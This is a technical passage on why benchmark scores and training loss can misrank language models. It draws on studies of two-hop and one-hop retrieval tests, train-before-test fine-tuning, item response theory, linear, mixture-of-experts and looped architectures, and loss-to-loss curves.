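| All 100 | 78 | 77 | 78% | 77% |

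A ranks first although it solves none of the hard questions and B solves most of them. The one-point lead is too small to be meaningful on 100 questions, but the difference on the hard ones is unlikely to be chance. If the models were equally good at these, B would have all seven correct answers only about 0.15% of the time. A benchmark ten times as large with the same proportions would still rank A first, with 780 correct answers to B's 770.

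Benchmark accuracy is a weighted sum, as loss is, but the people who build a benchmark set the weights when they choose how many questions of each kind to include. Here a small change in those numbers reverses the ranking. With 58 easy and 12 hard questions, and each model's accuracy within each group unchanged, B would score 76.7% and A 76.1%. With equal weight on the three groups, B would lead by 72% to 54%.

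A company that needs a model for routine questions may reasonably prefer A, but a researcher studying which design learns to reason further needs the separate rows.

### Scores at the level of guessing

If the hard questions are too hard for every model, reporting their scores in separate rows still won't show differences between the models. Allen-Zhu's 2-hop-L test shows that even simple questions can have this problem.

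The input gives the birth years of three people with random names, such as "Ann was born in the year of 1987." It then introduces three more people and pairs each with one of the first three, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann." The input ends with "Answer me: Bob was born in the year of", and the model must supply the year. To do this, it must find that Bob's year is the same as Ann's and then look up Ann's year, without writing out the intermediate step. The three years are distinct and between 1950 and 2009, so choosing one of them at random gives an accuracy of 33.3%.

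L is the number of tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text placed between the statements. With L = 0, the statements and the question total seven sentences, or about 100 tokens. A short instruction at the start explains that the input gives some years directly and others only through another person. The model writes up to ten tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step, and the answer counts as correct if it contains the right year. Each score comes from 1,000 examples.

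In Part 4.1, all the academic-scale models scored between 30% and 36%, even with L = 0. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. With L = 0, every design was within 5 points of guessing except the two 8-billion-parameter Transformers, one with Canon layers and one without, which reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

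The test seems to be difficult because of the extra step. When the input stated the requested person's year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model scored at least 99.1%. Adding three worked examples to the two-step prompt made no noticeable difference, and other wordings, answer formats and attributes such as cities led to the same conclusion.

A score of 50% is about eleven standard errors above guessing, so the larger Transformers have learned something, but the score alone doesn't show what. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

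$$\text{accuracy} = s + \frac{1-s}{3}$$

A model that solves a quarter of the questions and guesses among all three years on the rest would score 50%. So would a model that never solves a question but always rules out one wrong year and guesses between the other two.

For the remaining models, s is close to zero, whatever their architecture. One design might need twice as much training to learn the skill and another a hundred times as much, but both would score about 33% today. The ranking of models at this level is mostly luck. If 24 models guessed independently on 1,000 questions, their scores would typically range from about 30% to 36%. Near-perfect scores also hide differences. On some simple tests of finding a marked sentence in a long text, both strong and weak models score nearly 100%.

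Allen-Zhu concludes that if these models can barely do two-step reasoning without writing it out, differences between their scores on any benchmark can reflect very little of this ability, whatever the benchmark is called. The result applies to base models of this size that must answer without writing out intermediate steps. Larger models may well manage two steps, but three-step questions could still leave them guessing.

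### Preparation for the test

Models also differ in how much their training has prepared them for a particular benchmark. A model trained on many exam questions, even if none came from the benchmark itself, may have learned the expected format and usual subjects, and so outscore a model that would do better if both had equal practice.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to equalise this preparation in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They took 61 released models from six families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model on the same set of that benchmark's training questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

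Kendall's τ measures how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, or agreement on 88%, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement without fine-tuning was low even between benchmarks on the same subject. For the two mathematics benchmarks, the average τ was 0.55 without fine-tuning and 0.84 with it.

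Rankings changed most visibly on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions with short written answers. Qwen1.5-14B initially ranked 50th of the 61 models, just behind a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters, and rose to 14th after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it probably gave its answers in a form that the scoring program rejected, since a 14-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have stored less factual knowledge than that GPT-2 model.

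Fine-tuning also brought the benchmark rankings closer to rankings by bits per byte on texts written in 2025, raising the average τ from 0.48 to 0.74. For base models, bits per byte measured before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For models that had been trained to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

These results are good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but weaker evidence that a single ranking can describe all abilities. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any test will rank the largest models above the smallest once both have learned its format. Two architectures of equal size could still differ in one skill, and none of the 24 benchmarks isolates retrieval from the input or reasoning of a known depth. Accuracy after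 fine-tuning also measures how well a model can perform once adapted, which is more useful for choosing a model to adapt than for choosing one to use unchanged.

Preparation can be as basic as the frequency of words. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared how often each word occurs in a training collection and in a benchmark. If P(w) is the share of word w in the training text and Q(w) its share in the benchmark, their measure is

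$$\mathrm{UCE} = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

This is the loss, in bits per word, of a predictor that knows only how often each word appears in the training text. A word that appears once in every thousand words has a loss of about 10 bits, and one that appears once in every million has a loss of about 20. The loss is low when the training text often uses the benchmark's words.

Kim and colleagues trained Transformers of three sizes from scratch on up to four text collections, with the same training settings for each collection. On all ten benchmarks, collections whose word frequencies were closer to the benchmark's gave higher accuracy. Models trained on C4, an older collection of web pages, scored higher on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, than models trained on two newer and more highly regarded collections. C4's word frequencies were closer to those of both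 tests.

Text collections differ in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match within one collection. From FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, they kept the 20% of documents that best matched the combined vocabulary of seven benchmarks. They trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on either the selected text or the same amount of randomly chosen text. Training on the selected text raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks from 59.1% to 61.9%. On four other benchmarks, accuracy rose only from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the variation between seeds.

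Copied test questions explain little of this gain. On another collection, DCLM, the gain was 4.1 points in a comparison with matching seeds. Removing every document that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark question reduced it to 3.4 points. Some of the gain may still reflect real knowledge, because documents that use a benchmark's words are often about its subjects. Word frequencies also did not predict the order on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

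Architecture studies that train every design on the same text, such as Allen-Zhu's, avoid these differences in preparation.

### Training curves

Allen-Zhu compares accuracy throughout training and checks whether one design stays ahead, because a single checkpoint can score well by chance. On the harder part of ARC, the accuracy curves of the plain Transformer and the version with Canon layers crossed so often that he had to average five neighbouring checkpoints to separate them.

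Curves reduce only some of the noise. All checkpoints of a run share the same initial weights and data order, so a design that got a lucky seed can stay ahead throughout training. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* also points out that every checkpoint answers the same questions, so even a perfectly smooth curve contains no information about sampling error.

### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

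Some benchmarks separate models more clearly than others. Heineman and colleagues call the spread of scores across a group of models the signal, and the variation over the last checkpoints of a run the noise:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the last checkpoints}}{\text{their mean}}$$

Here m_j is the score of model j, and m̄ is the models' average score. For example, models might score between 30% and 42%, with an average of 36%. If the last checkpoints of a run also average 36%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the signal is 20 times the noise.

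Heineman and colleagues tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio identifies benchmarks that are useful in small experiments. Using models trained on 25 text collections, they measured how often a pair of small models ranked in the same order as the corresponding pair of one-billion-parameter models. They call this share decision accuracy, and chance would give 50%. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

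The ratio can also guide the choice of questions within a benchmark. Using it to select 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven subjects.

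Averaging scores over the last several checkpoints reduces noise without changing the questions. For the average of 30 benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% when scores from 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the order of the larger models.

Selecting tests for signal leaves out skills that current models have yet to learn. A test on which every model guesses has almost no signal, so this method would discard the two-hop test and keep tests that the models can already partly do. The method is still sensible for choosing training data on a small budget.

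### Bits per byte of the correct answer

Heineman and colleagues also scored models by the bits per byte of the correct answer to capture improvements that accuracy misses. This measure falls gradually as the answer becomes more probable. The table shows decision accuracy when results from 150-million-parameter models are used to predict the order of one-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
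|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics problems) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The improvement is largest on mathematics, where small models almost never produce a correct solution but still differ in the probability they assign to one. However, decision accuracy applies the same kind of score to the small and large models, so a high value shows that a ranking is repeatable but does not guarantee that it reflects the intended skill.

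Bits per byte of the correct answer also ignores the wrong options. Suppose one model gives the correct answer, "breathing mask", a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.08, while another model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. Only the first model answers correctly, but the second has the better score, at 0.17 bits per byte against 0.24.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports a case in which accuracy and loss ranked two models differently. The experiments trained models repeatedly on a limited amount of text, comparing ordinary training with DiLoCo, in which groups of processors train separate copies of a model and merge them at intervals. After 5,722 steps, the DiLoCo model had a HellaSwag accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 40.7% for the ordinarily trained model with the lowest loss. But the DiLoCo model was slightly worse in bits per byte on the correct HellaSwag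 answers (0.903 against 0.898) and in loss on new text (3.128 against 3.091).

Min describes this as one of the few cases where loss and benchmark accuracy consistently disagreed. In most of the other experiments, bits per byte gave smoother curves than accuracy and led to the same choice of training settings as loss. Bits per byte is therefore good for reducing noise, but it brings back some of the weaknesses of loss.

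### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same table of right and wrong answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies its simplest version, the Rasch model, to the answers of many language models. With ability θ for model m and difficulty b for question i, the probability of a correct answer is

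$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. A fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable.

This lets benchmark authors group questions by difficulty without relying on their own judgement. It does not by itself correct the ranking in the earlier example, because when all models answer the same questions, the Rasch ability estimate depends only on the number of correct answers. Model A, with 78 correct answers, still ranks above model B, with 77.

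*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a version with a second number for each question, called its discrimination, which describes how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Once the values for the questions are known, a model's rank depends on the sum of the discriminations of the questions it got right. In the example, A solves eight more easy and medium questions than B, and B solves seven more hard ones than A. If the easy and medium questions each have a discrimination of 1, B ranks first when the hard ones each have a discrimination above 8/7, or about 1.14. Difficulty affects the ranking only when models are tested on different questions.

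Both versions give each model a single ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that a model with higher ability must then have a higher predicted chance of success on every question. Neither version can represent one model being better at easy questions and another at hard ones. The paper's method, LSIRM, also places models and questions on a map, and the distance between a model and a question affects the predicted chance of a correct answer. Two models with similar overall ability can therefore have different strengths.

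More flexible methods need more data, and a table of right and wrong answers contains limited information. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the probability a model gave to the correct option, where available, so an answer can count as a fraction between 0 and 1. The paper also cites simulations in which unusual distributions of ability among the models made the estimates less reliable.

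Questions that no model can answer remain a problem. If every answer to a question is wrong, the estimate of its difficulty has no upper limit, and if every model guesses, the pattern of right answers is random. A more detailed statistical model of the two-hop test results would not show which architecture is closer to learning the skill.

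## How good scores can hide weak retrieval and reasoning

A model can predict text better by storing more facts in its weights or by making better use of its input. Suppose an article says that a lighthouse opened in 1887 and repeats the year 600 tokens later. A model that memorised the year during training can predict it both times. A model that never learned the year can still predict the second mention by looking back at the first. Both abilities lower the loss, so the loss alone does not show which one a model has.

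Loss and benchmark scores are both weighted averages, so strength in retrieval can make up for weakness in reasoning, and vice versa. This matters most when researchers compare architectures, because architectures differ in how easily they learn each ability.

### Linear models and the birth-year test

The clearest example is Allen-Zhu's comparison of a plain Transformer with three linear models, Mamba2, GLA5 and GDN2, all with 8 billion parameters. GLA5 and GDN2 are his improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. They use fewer parameters for the gate that rescales a layer's output and more for the rest of the layer. All four models trained on a trillion tokens from the same collection with the same tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable.

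| Model | WikiText perplexity | Average of 13 benchmarks | JRT | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.60 | 66.9 | 64.7 | 51.3 |
| Mamba2 | 9.36 | 67.3 | 61.4 | 39.2 |
| GLA5 | 9.47 | 67.6 | 61.0 | 44.8 |
| GDN2 | 9.38 | 68.0 | 61.3 | 42.7 |

Every linear model does better than the Transformer on both perplexity and the 13-benchmark average. The benchmark leads are at most 1.1 points, so some could be due to seed variation. Still, someone who saw only these two columns would conclude that the linear models are at least as good.

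The other two columns suggest a weakness in the linear models. The Transformer leads on both JRT (Just Read Twice), which tests whether a model can find facts in passages of up to about 2,000 tokens, and BabiLong, which has short puzzles hidden in unrelated text. But the questions also involve reading comprehension or reasoning, and BabiLong scores are noisy, so neither test clearly shows what the linear models lack.

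Allen-Zhu therefore built a test of retrieval alone, called 1-hop-L. It has the same background text, closing question and scoring as the 2-hop-L test described earlier, but the answer takes only one look-up. The input gives the birth years of five people, and the model must supply one person's year. The names are random, so stored knowledge doesn't help.

The question is always about the first person. If it were about the last, a model could answer correctly by copying the nearest year without matching the name. Choosing one of the five years at random would give 20% accuracy.

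The table shows the results at 8 billion parameters, including versions of each design with Canon layers.

| Background tokens | Two Transformers | Six linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | at most 50.2% |

Every model can do the task without background text, so the later errors do not come from an unfamiliar question format. With 2,000 tokens of background text, or a few pages, the best linear model gets almost a third of the answers wrong. If it guesses among the five years whenever retrieval fails, it retrieves the year only about 60% of the time.

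These figures use the best learning rate for each design and length, but two checkpoints trained at the same learning rate show the same gap. GDN2 with Canon layers scores 67.9 on the 13 benchmarks, and the Transformer with Canon layers scores 67.1. With 2,000 background tokens, the GDN2 checkpoint retrieves the year 68.2% of the time and the Transformer 98.2%. The standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain a gap of 30. Seed variation is also unlikely to explain it, because the weaker Transformer beat the best linear model at all three model sizes and at every background length from 500 to 4,000 tokens.

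The training conditions mostly favoured the linear models, which took two to three times as many optimisation steps on the same number of tokens. At the two smaller sizes, they also trained on longer inputs, of 16,384 and 12,288 tokens, while the Transformers trained on inputs of 4,096.

The Transformer's advantage depends on keeping the input within its training length. With 5,000 background tokens, the plain Transformers scored between 0.0% and 2.6%, and the best linear models beat them. Even with 4,000, the statements and the question can make the input slightly longer than the training length.

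Allen-Zhu accepts the linear models' benchmark scores as genuine. He attributes them to stored knowledge, which the 13 benchmarks mostly test and which linear models are good at storing. In the synthetic tests of Part 4.1, he found that they held about 40% more facts per parameter than Transformers. Perplexity on Wikipedia text probably doesn't reveal the gap for a similar reason, since only a small share of the text's tokens depend strongly on a detail from hundreds of tokens earlier.

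### Why needle tests miss the gap

Many papers on linear models do test retrieval, but with a "needle in a haystack" test. The version Allen-Zhu used, NIAH-S, hides one artificial sentence, such as "One of the special magic numbers ..." in a long text. The model then has to give the number.

With 500 tokens of text, all 24 of Allen-Zhu's designs scored at least 99.4% at all three sizes. His 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 and GDN2 models scored 100% on one variant with 8,000 tokens, twice the length of their training inputs. From these scores alone, these models would seem to retrieve well from long inputs.

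Allen-Zhu argues that the needle is easy to retrieve because it stands out. A linear model has to select what to keep in its memory before it reaches the question. A sentence about magic numbers in the middle of an essay is obviously worth keeping, whereas a birth year looks like any other detail in a biography. The linear models' retrieval was still imperfect when he replaced birth years with cities, college names or full birth dates.

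NIAH-S also contains only one needle, while 1-hop-L contains five similar statements and requires the model to match each year to the right name. Confusion between the statements could account for some of the errors. Testing 1-hop-L with one ordinary statement, or NIAH-S with five needles, would help separate the two effects. Whichever effect is responsible, a perfect score with one conspicuous sentence is poor evidence that a model can retrieve ordinary details.

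### Memory size or slow learning

Linear models have a memory of fixed size, but its raw size probably doesn't explain their errors here. The memory of an 8-billion-parameter model holds about 34 million numbers, or about a million in each of its 32 blocks. Specifying one of the 60 possible years takes about 6 bits, so the five years need about 30 bits, and the names perhaps a few hundred more.

A larger memory did not reliably help either. The memory grows from about 20 million numbers at 3 billion parameters to 34 million at 8 billion. With Canon layers and 2,000 background tokens, GDN2's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 68.2% between these sizes, but GLA5's fell from 71.4% to 66.6%. A better rule for updating the memory does not seem to solve the problem either. GDN2 was no more reliable overall than the simpler GLA5, even though Gated DeltaNet's rule of writing only corrections should help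 with recall.

Allen-Zhu's explanation is that linear models learn this skill slowly because they must learn to preserve every name and year while hundreds of tokens of other text pass through the same memory. A Transformer keeps every token and only has to learn to find the right ones. With 500 background tokens, the linear models' lowest accuracy rose from 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters to 94.9% at 8 billion.

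That improvement fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the larger models had more memory as well as more parameters. Accuracy alone also cannot show whether a model failed to store the year or failed to read it back. Allen-Zhu leaves open the possibility that linear models would become reliable at these lengths with better data or much longer training, perhaps on 10 trillion tokens. His result applies to a given amount of training and does not set a limit on what linear models can ever do.

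### Mixture-of-experts models

Another trade-off appears in mixture-of-experts models, which can have more parameters without a matching increase in computation per token. In an ordinary (dense) Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several such networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model's total parameters include all the experts, while its active parameters are only the ones used to process a single token.

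If a layer has E experts and uses K of them for each token, its sparsity is

$$S = \frac{E-K}{E}$$

With 64 experts and 2 in use, the sparsity S is about 0.97. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that for a fixed amount of training computation, sparser models reach a lower loss, as long as the total number of parameters can grow. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same trend at every budget. Someone with enough memory who chose a design by loss alone would therefore make the model as sparse as possible.

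The extra experts help with some skills much more than others. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) first showed this with small models trained on two artificial tasks. In one, a model memorised a phone book of random names and eight-digit numbers. Its capacity was the largest phone book from which it could recall more than 90% of the numbers. It depended on total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many.

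In the other task, the model received a list of connections in a network of 50 points and had to write the shortest path between two of the points. The test used new networks, so memorising old answers did not help. Adding experts improved accuracy only slightly, and accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

A proof for models with a single layer suggests why. The problem is to decide whether a path of exactly two steps connects two given points in a network. A dense model can solve it if its width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) equals the number of points. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a model with K experts and the same total number of parameters must be narrower:

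$$m_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{m_{\text{dense}}}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Jelassi and colleagues prove that a sparse model below a certain width cannot solve the path-finding problem, however many experts it has. Dividing a fixed number of parameters among enough experts makes the model narrower than this, although a dense model of the same size can solve the problem. The proof does not cover models with many layers, which could find the path in stages.

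They then trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or of mathematics. At equal total parameters, the mixture-of-experts models roughly matched the dense ones on questions about world knowledge but scored lower on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks. The accuracy of the larger mixture-of-experts models also dropped more from mathematics problems in their training data to new ones, which suggests that they relied more on memorisation.

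At equal perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models did better than the dense models on world knowledge and about as well on commonsense and mathematics. In this experiment, perplexity was therefore a reasonable guide to the skills that Jelassi and colleagues call reasoning, but it understated the mixture-of-experts models' world knowledge.

Abnar and colleagues also compared models at equal loss, but found a somewhat different pattern. Loss predicted accuracy equally well at every level of sparsity for language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge, but on reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser models with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suggest that sparser models do too little computation per token, but they did not test this explanation and warn that the effect might shrink with larger training budgets.

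In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) report that, among models with identical training loss, those that did more computation per token were more accurate on reasoning tasks, while performance on memorisation tasks improved with the number of parameters. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra computation when answering changed these trends.

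The studies may disagree because they used different benchmarks and measured loss on different text. Jelassi and colleagues' training text, for example, included Wikipedia and the training questions of their benchmarks. In all three studies, though, when models with equal loss performed differently, the sparser ones did better on knowledge or the denser ones did better on tasks that require more processing of the input.

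### Stacked and looped Transformers

Mixture-of-experts models add parameters without much extra computation, while looped Transformers add computation by passing the text through the same layers several times. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) explains that looping separates a model's computational depth from its parameter count. Each pass can build on the previous one, which should help with problems that take several steps, but the model has fewer parameters to store facts in.

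The first evidence came from *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024). It tested MIDAS, a method meant to reduce training compute by starting with a shallow network and deepening it in stages, duplicating a block of middle layers each time. At 8 billion parameters, the MIDAS model had a loss of 1.844, compared with 1.841 for a model trained the ordinary way on the same data, but it scored 43.1% on mathematics word problems, compared with 34.9%. At 2 billion parameters, the MIDAS model had a loss of 1.929, compared with 1.926, and scored 38.2%, compared with 27.1%.

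A calculator program did the arithmetic in these tests, so the scores reflect whether the model set up the right calculation. Accuracy on questions about stored facts hardly changed at either size.

Some of the difference in mathematics scores may be noise. With an older stacking method at 1 billion parameters, models trained on two different schedules scored 23.5% and 17.3%, and the one with the lower loss had the lower score. But the gains from MIDAS are larger than that difference, and they also appeared after fine-tuning on GSM8K. After this fine-tuning, MIDAS raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy without a calculator from 5.3% to 10.4%, averaged over three runs.

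The duplicated layers remained similar throughout training, so the finished network resembled a looped one. This led Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) to test looping directly in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. They trained a 24-layer Transformer with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, along with shallower models that ran their layers either once or several times. The table shows some of the results, with accuracies in per cent.

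| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Open-book questions | Word problems | Variable assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

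Closed-book questions require stored facts, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. In variable assignment, a set of artificial tests, an easy item gives the model "a=1, b=2, c=6", and the model must find the value of b. A harder item gives "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b", and the model must find the value of d, which requires finding that d equals b and then looking up b.

The 4-layer model that runs six times does as much computation as the 24-layer model but has only a sixth as many parameters in its layers. Its perplexity and its score on closed-book questions are much worse, but it scores 9.4 points higher on variable assignment. Perplexity therefore ranks these two models correctly for stored knowledge but in the wrong order for variable assignment.

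The result for word problems is less certain. A model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3%, above the 24-layer model's 29.3%. Another model with the same number of parameters and the same computation looped only its middle layers, and it had a lower perplexity (7.81) but scored only 28.3%. On open-book questions, looping closed much of the gap to the 24-layer model, but the 24-layer model still scored higher.

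Saunshi and colleagues also compared the models at equal perplexity by plotting accuracy against the logarithm of perplexity at successive checkpoints. On closed-book questions, the looped and ordinary models lay on roughly the same line, so perplexity predicted how well either kind of model had stored facts. On open-book questions and word problems, the looped model was more accurate at the same perplexity.

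Their last experiment kept all 24 layers and added a term to the training objective that pushes successive blocks of layers towards similar weights. With a strong version of this term and blocks of four layers, perplexity was almost unchanged, at 7.38 compared with 7.40 for ordinary training, but accuracy rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on word problems and from 47.5% to 57.2% on variable assignment.

A weaker version of the term lowered the variable-assignment score to 42.5%, so the benefit depends on its strength. But in all four experiments that used the stronger term, with blocks of 4 to 12 layers, both scores were higher than with ordinary training.

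### Equal loss, different transfer

In the examples so far, a more detailed breakdown of the loss could in principle reveal the difference. For instance, measuring the loss separately on tokens that depend on distant text should reveal a linear model's weak retrieval. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, where models make nearly identical predictions but differ in what they can learn next.

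They generated text from artificial grammars and other known processes, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. The models filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one, but the loss has the same form. It splits into two parts:

$$L = H + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{true}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

The first part of the loss, H, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero for a perfect predictor. All models that reach the minimum loss therefore give the same probabilities for text of this kind, so no breakdown of the loss can distinguish them.

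To measure what the models had learned, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations of a sentence to identify hidden grammatical categories used to generate that sentence. The table gives the results for two such tasks, where the lowest possible loss is 3.196.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
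| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The models in the first two rows have the same architecture and 235 million parameters. The third row is a hypothetical model whose internal representation of a sentence consists only of the correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss and the worst results on both tasks. Ordinary training evidently produced representations that contain more useful information than the predictions require.

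Accuracy also differed at similar loss when nobody had deliberately weakened a model. It kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Larger models scored up to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

Liu and colleagues link these differences to flatness, or how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Each training step uses a random sample of text, so the weights keep moving even at the minimum loss. They prove that under certain conditions the weights drift towards flatter regions. In their measurements, the model with ordinary training was more than twice as flat as the one trained to transfer badly. The proof supports the explanation only indirectly, because it covers plain stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate, while the experiments used a different optimiser, AdamW.

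The experiment proves that equal loss does not guarantee equal usefulness for later training. It is weaker evidence about today's large language models, which train on text far too varied for them to come this close to the minimum loss. The stacking results are closer to normal practice because those models trained on real text, and their mathematics scores differed even though their losses were almost equal.

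### What counts as reasoning

These studies use the word "reasoning" for different skills, and they sometimes classify the same benchmark differently. In SQuAD, a model answers questions about a short passage. Allen-Zhu classifies it as a retrieval test, Abnar and colleagues group it with tasks that presumably need more reasoning, and Saunshi and colleagues group it with open-book questions, which they also associate with reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues classify HellaSwag as a reasoning task, but Allen-Zhu treats benchmarks of this kind mainly as tests of knowledge and common sense.

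Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge in their study of looped models that reasoning has no precise definition. Even their variable-assignment tests mix two skills, since the easy items need only one look-up, as 1-hop-L does, and the harder ones need two. In the earlier stacking study, MIDAS's advantage was largest on the easy items, so some of what looks like better reasoning may be better retrieval. The results therefore support claims about particular designs and tests, such as linear models and the retrieval of ordinary details, but not a general claim that low loss hides poor reasoning.

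Researchers also found most of these weaknesses without synthetic pretraining. Allen-Zhu generated the 1-hop-L questions artificially, but the models that answered them had trained on ordinary web text. The same is true of the variable-assignment tests and the comparisons on open-book questions. When models have already partly learned a skill, a well-designed test is enough to reveal a difference between them and costs far less than training new models.

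The case for synthetic pretraining is stronger when every model is guessing, as almost all of Allen-Zhu's were on 2-hop-L. Even then, a little fine-tuning can sometimes reveal a difference between the models. In the stacking study, the ordinary model and the MIDAS model both scored about 20%, no better than guessing, on variable-assignment items that required three look-ups. After fine-tuning on just 64 examples, half with two look-ups and half with three, the MIDAS model was ahead by more than 20 points.

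## When loss does rank models correctly

Loss is less likely to misrank models in most other comparisons. Among models trained on the same text, those with lower loss usually do better on standard benchmarks, and those with equal loss usually get similar scores. Laboratories rely on this pattern whenever they use loss to choose an architecture or learning rate.

Loss can be expected to rank models correctly because almost anything a model can learn from text, from spelling to chemistry, makes some later token easier to predict and so lowers the loss. Two models with the same loss on the same text have therefore learned things that are equally useful for prediction in total, although these may be different things.

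### Equal loss on the same training text

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the regularity on more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama-style Transformers and Mamba models, the linear design that preceded Mamba2, on three text collections, and added models released by other groups. Their main models had about 420 million parameters.

For each checkpoint they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on the correct answers to nine multiple-choice tests. The tests were MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, both parts of ARC, and four tests of everyday reasoning (COPA, WinoGrande, SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA). Plotting one loss against the other gives a smooth curve:

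$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

The two E values are the lowest losses this kind of model could reach on the text and on the test, and K and κ are fitted to the checkpoints. A model moves down its curve as training continues.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time and retrained from scratch. If the new checkpoints fall on the old curve, a given loss still goes with the same test result, although the change may affect how quickly the loss falls. A new curve means that the same loss goes with a different result.

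Changing the training text produced a new curve every time, but changing the model size, the length of the training inputs, the learning rate or its schedule made almost no difference. Replacing the Transformer with Mamba usually had a minor effect, as did changing the tokenizer once the losses were converted to bits per byte.

The table compares pairs of models after about 8 billion training tokens. The last column gives the average loss on the correct answers to five of the tests.

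| Training text | Model | Loss on new text from the same collection | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.68 |
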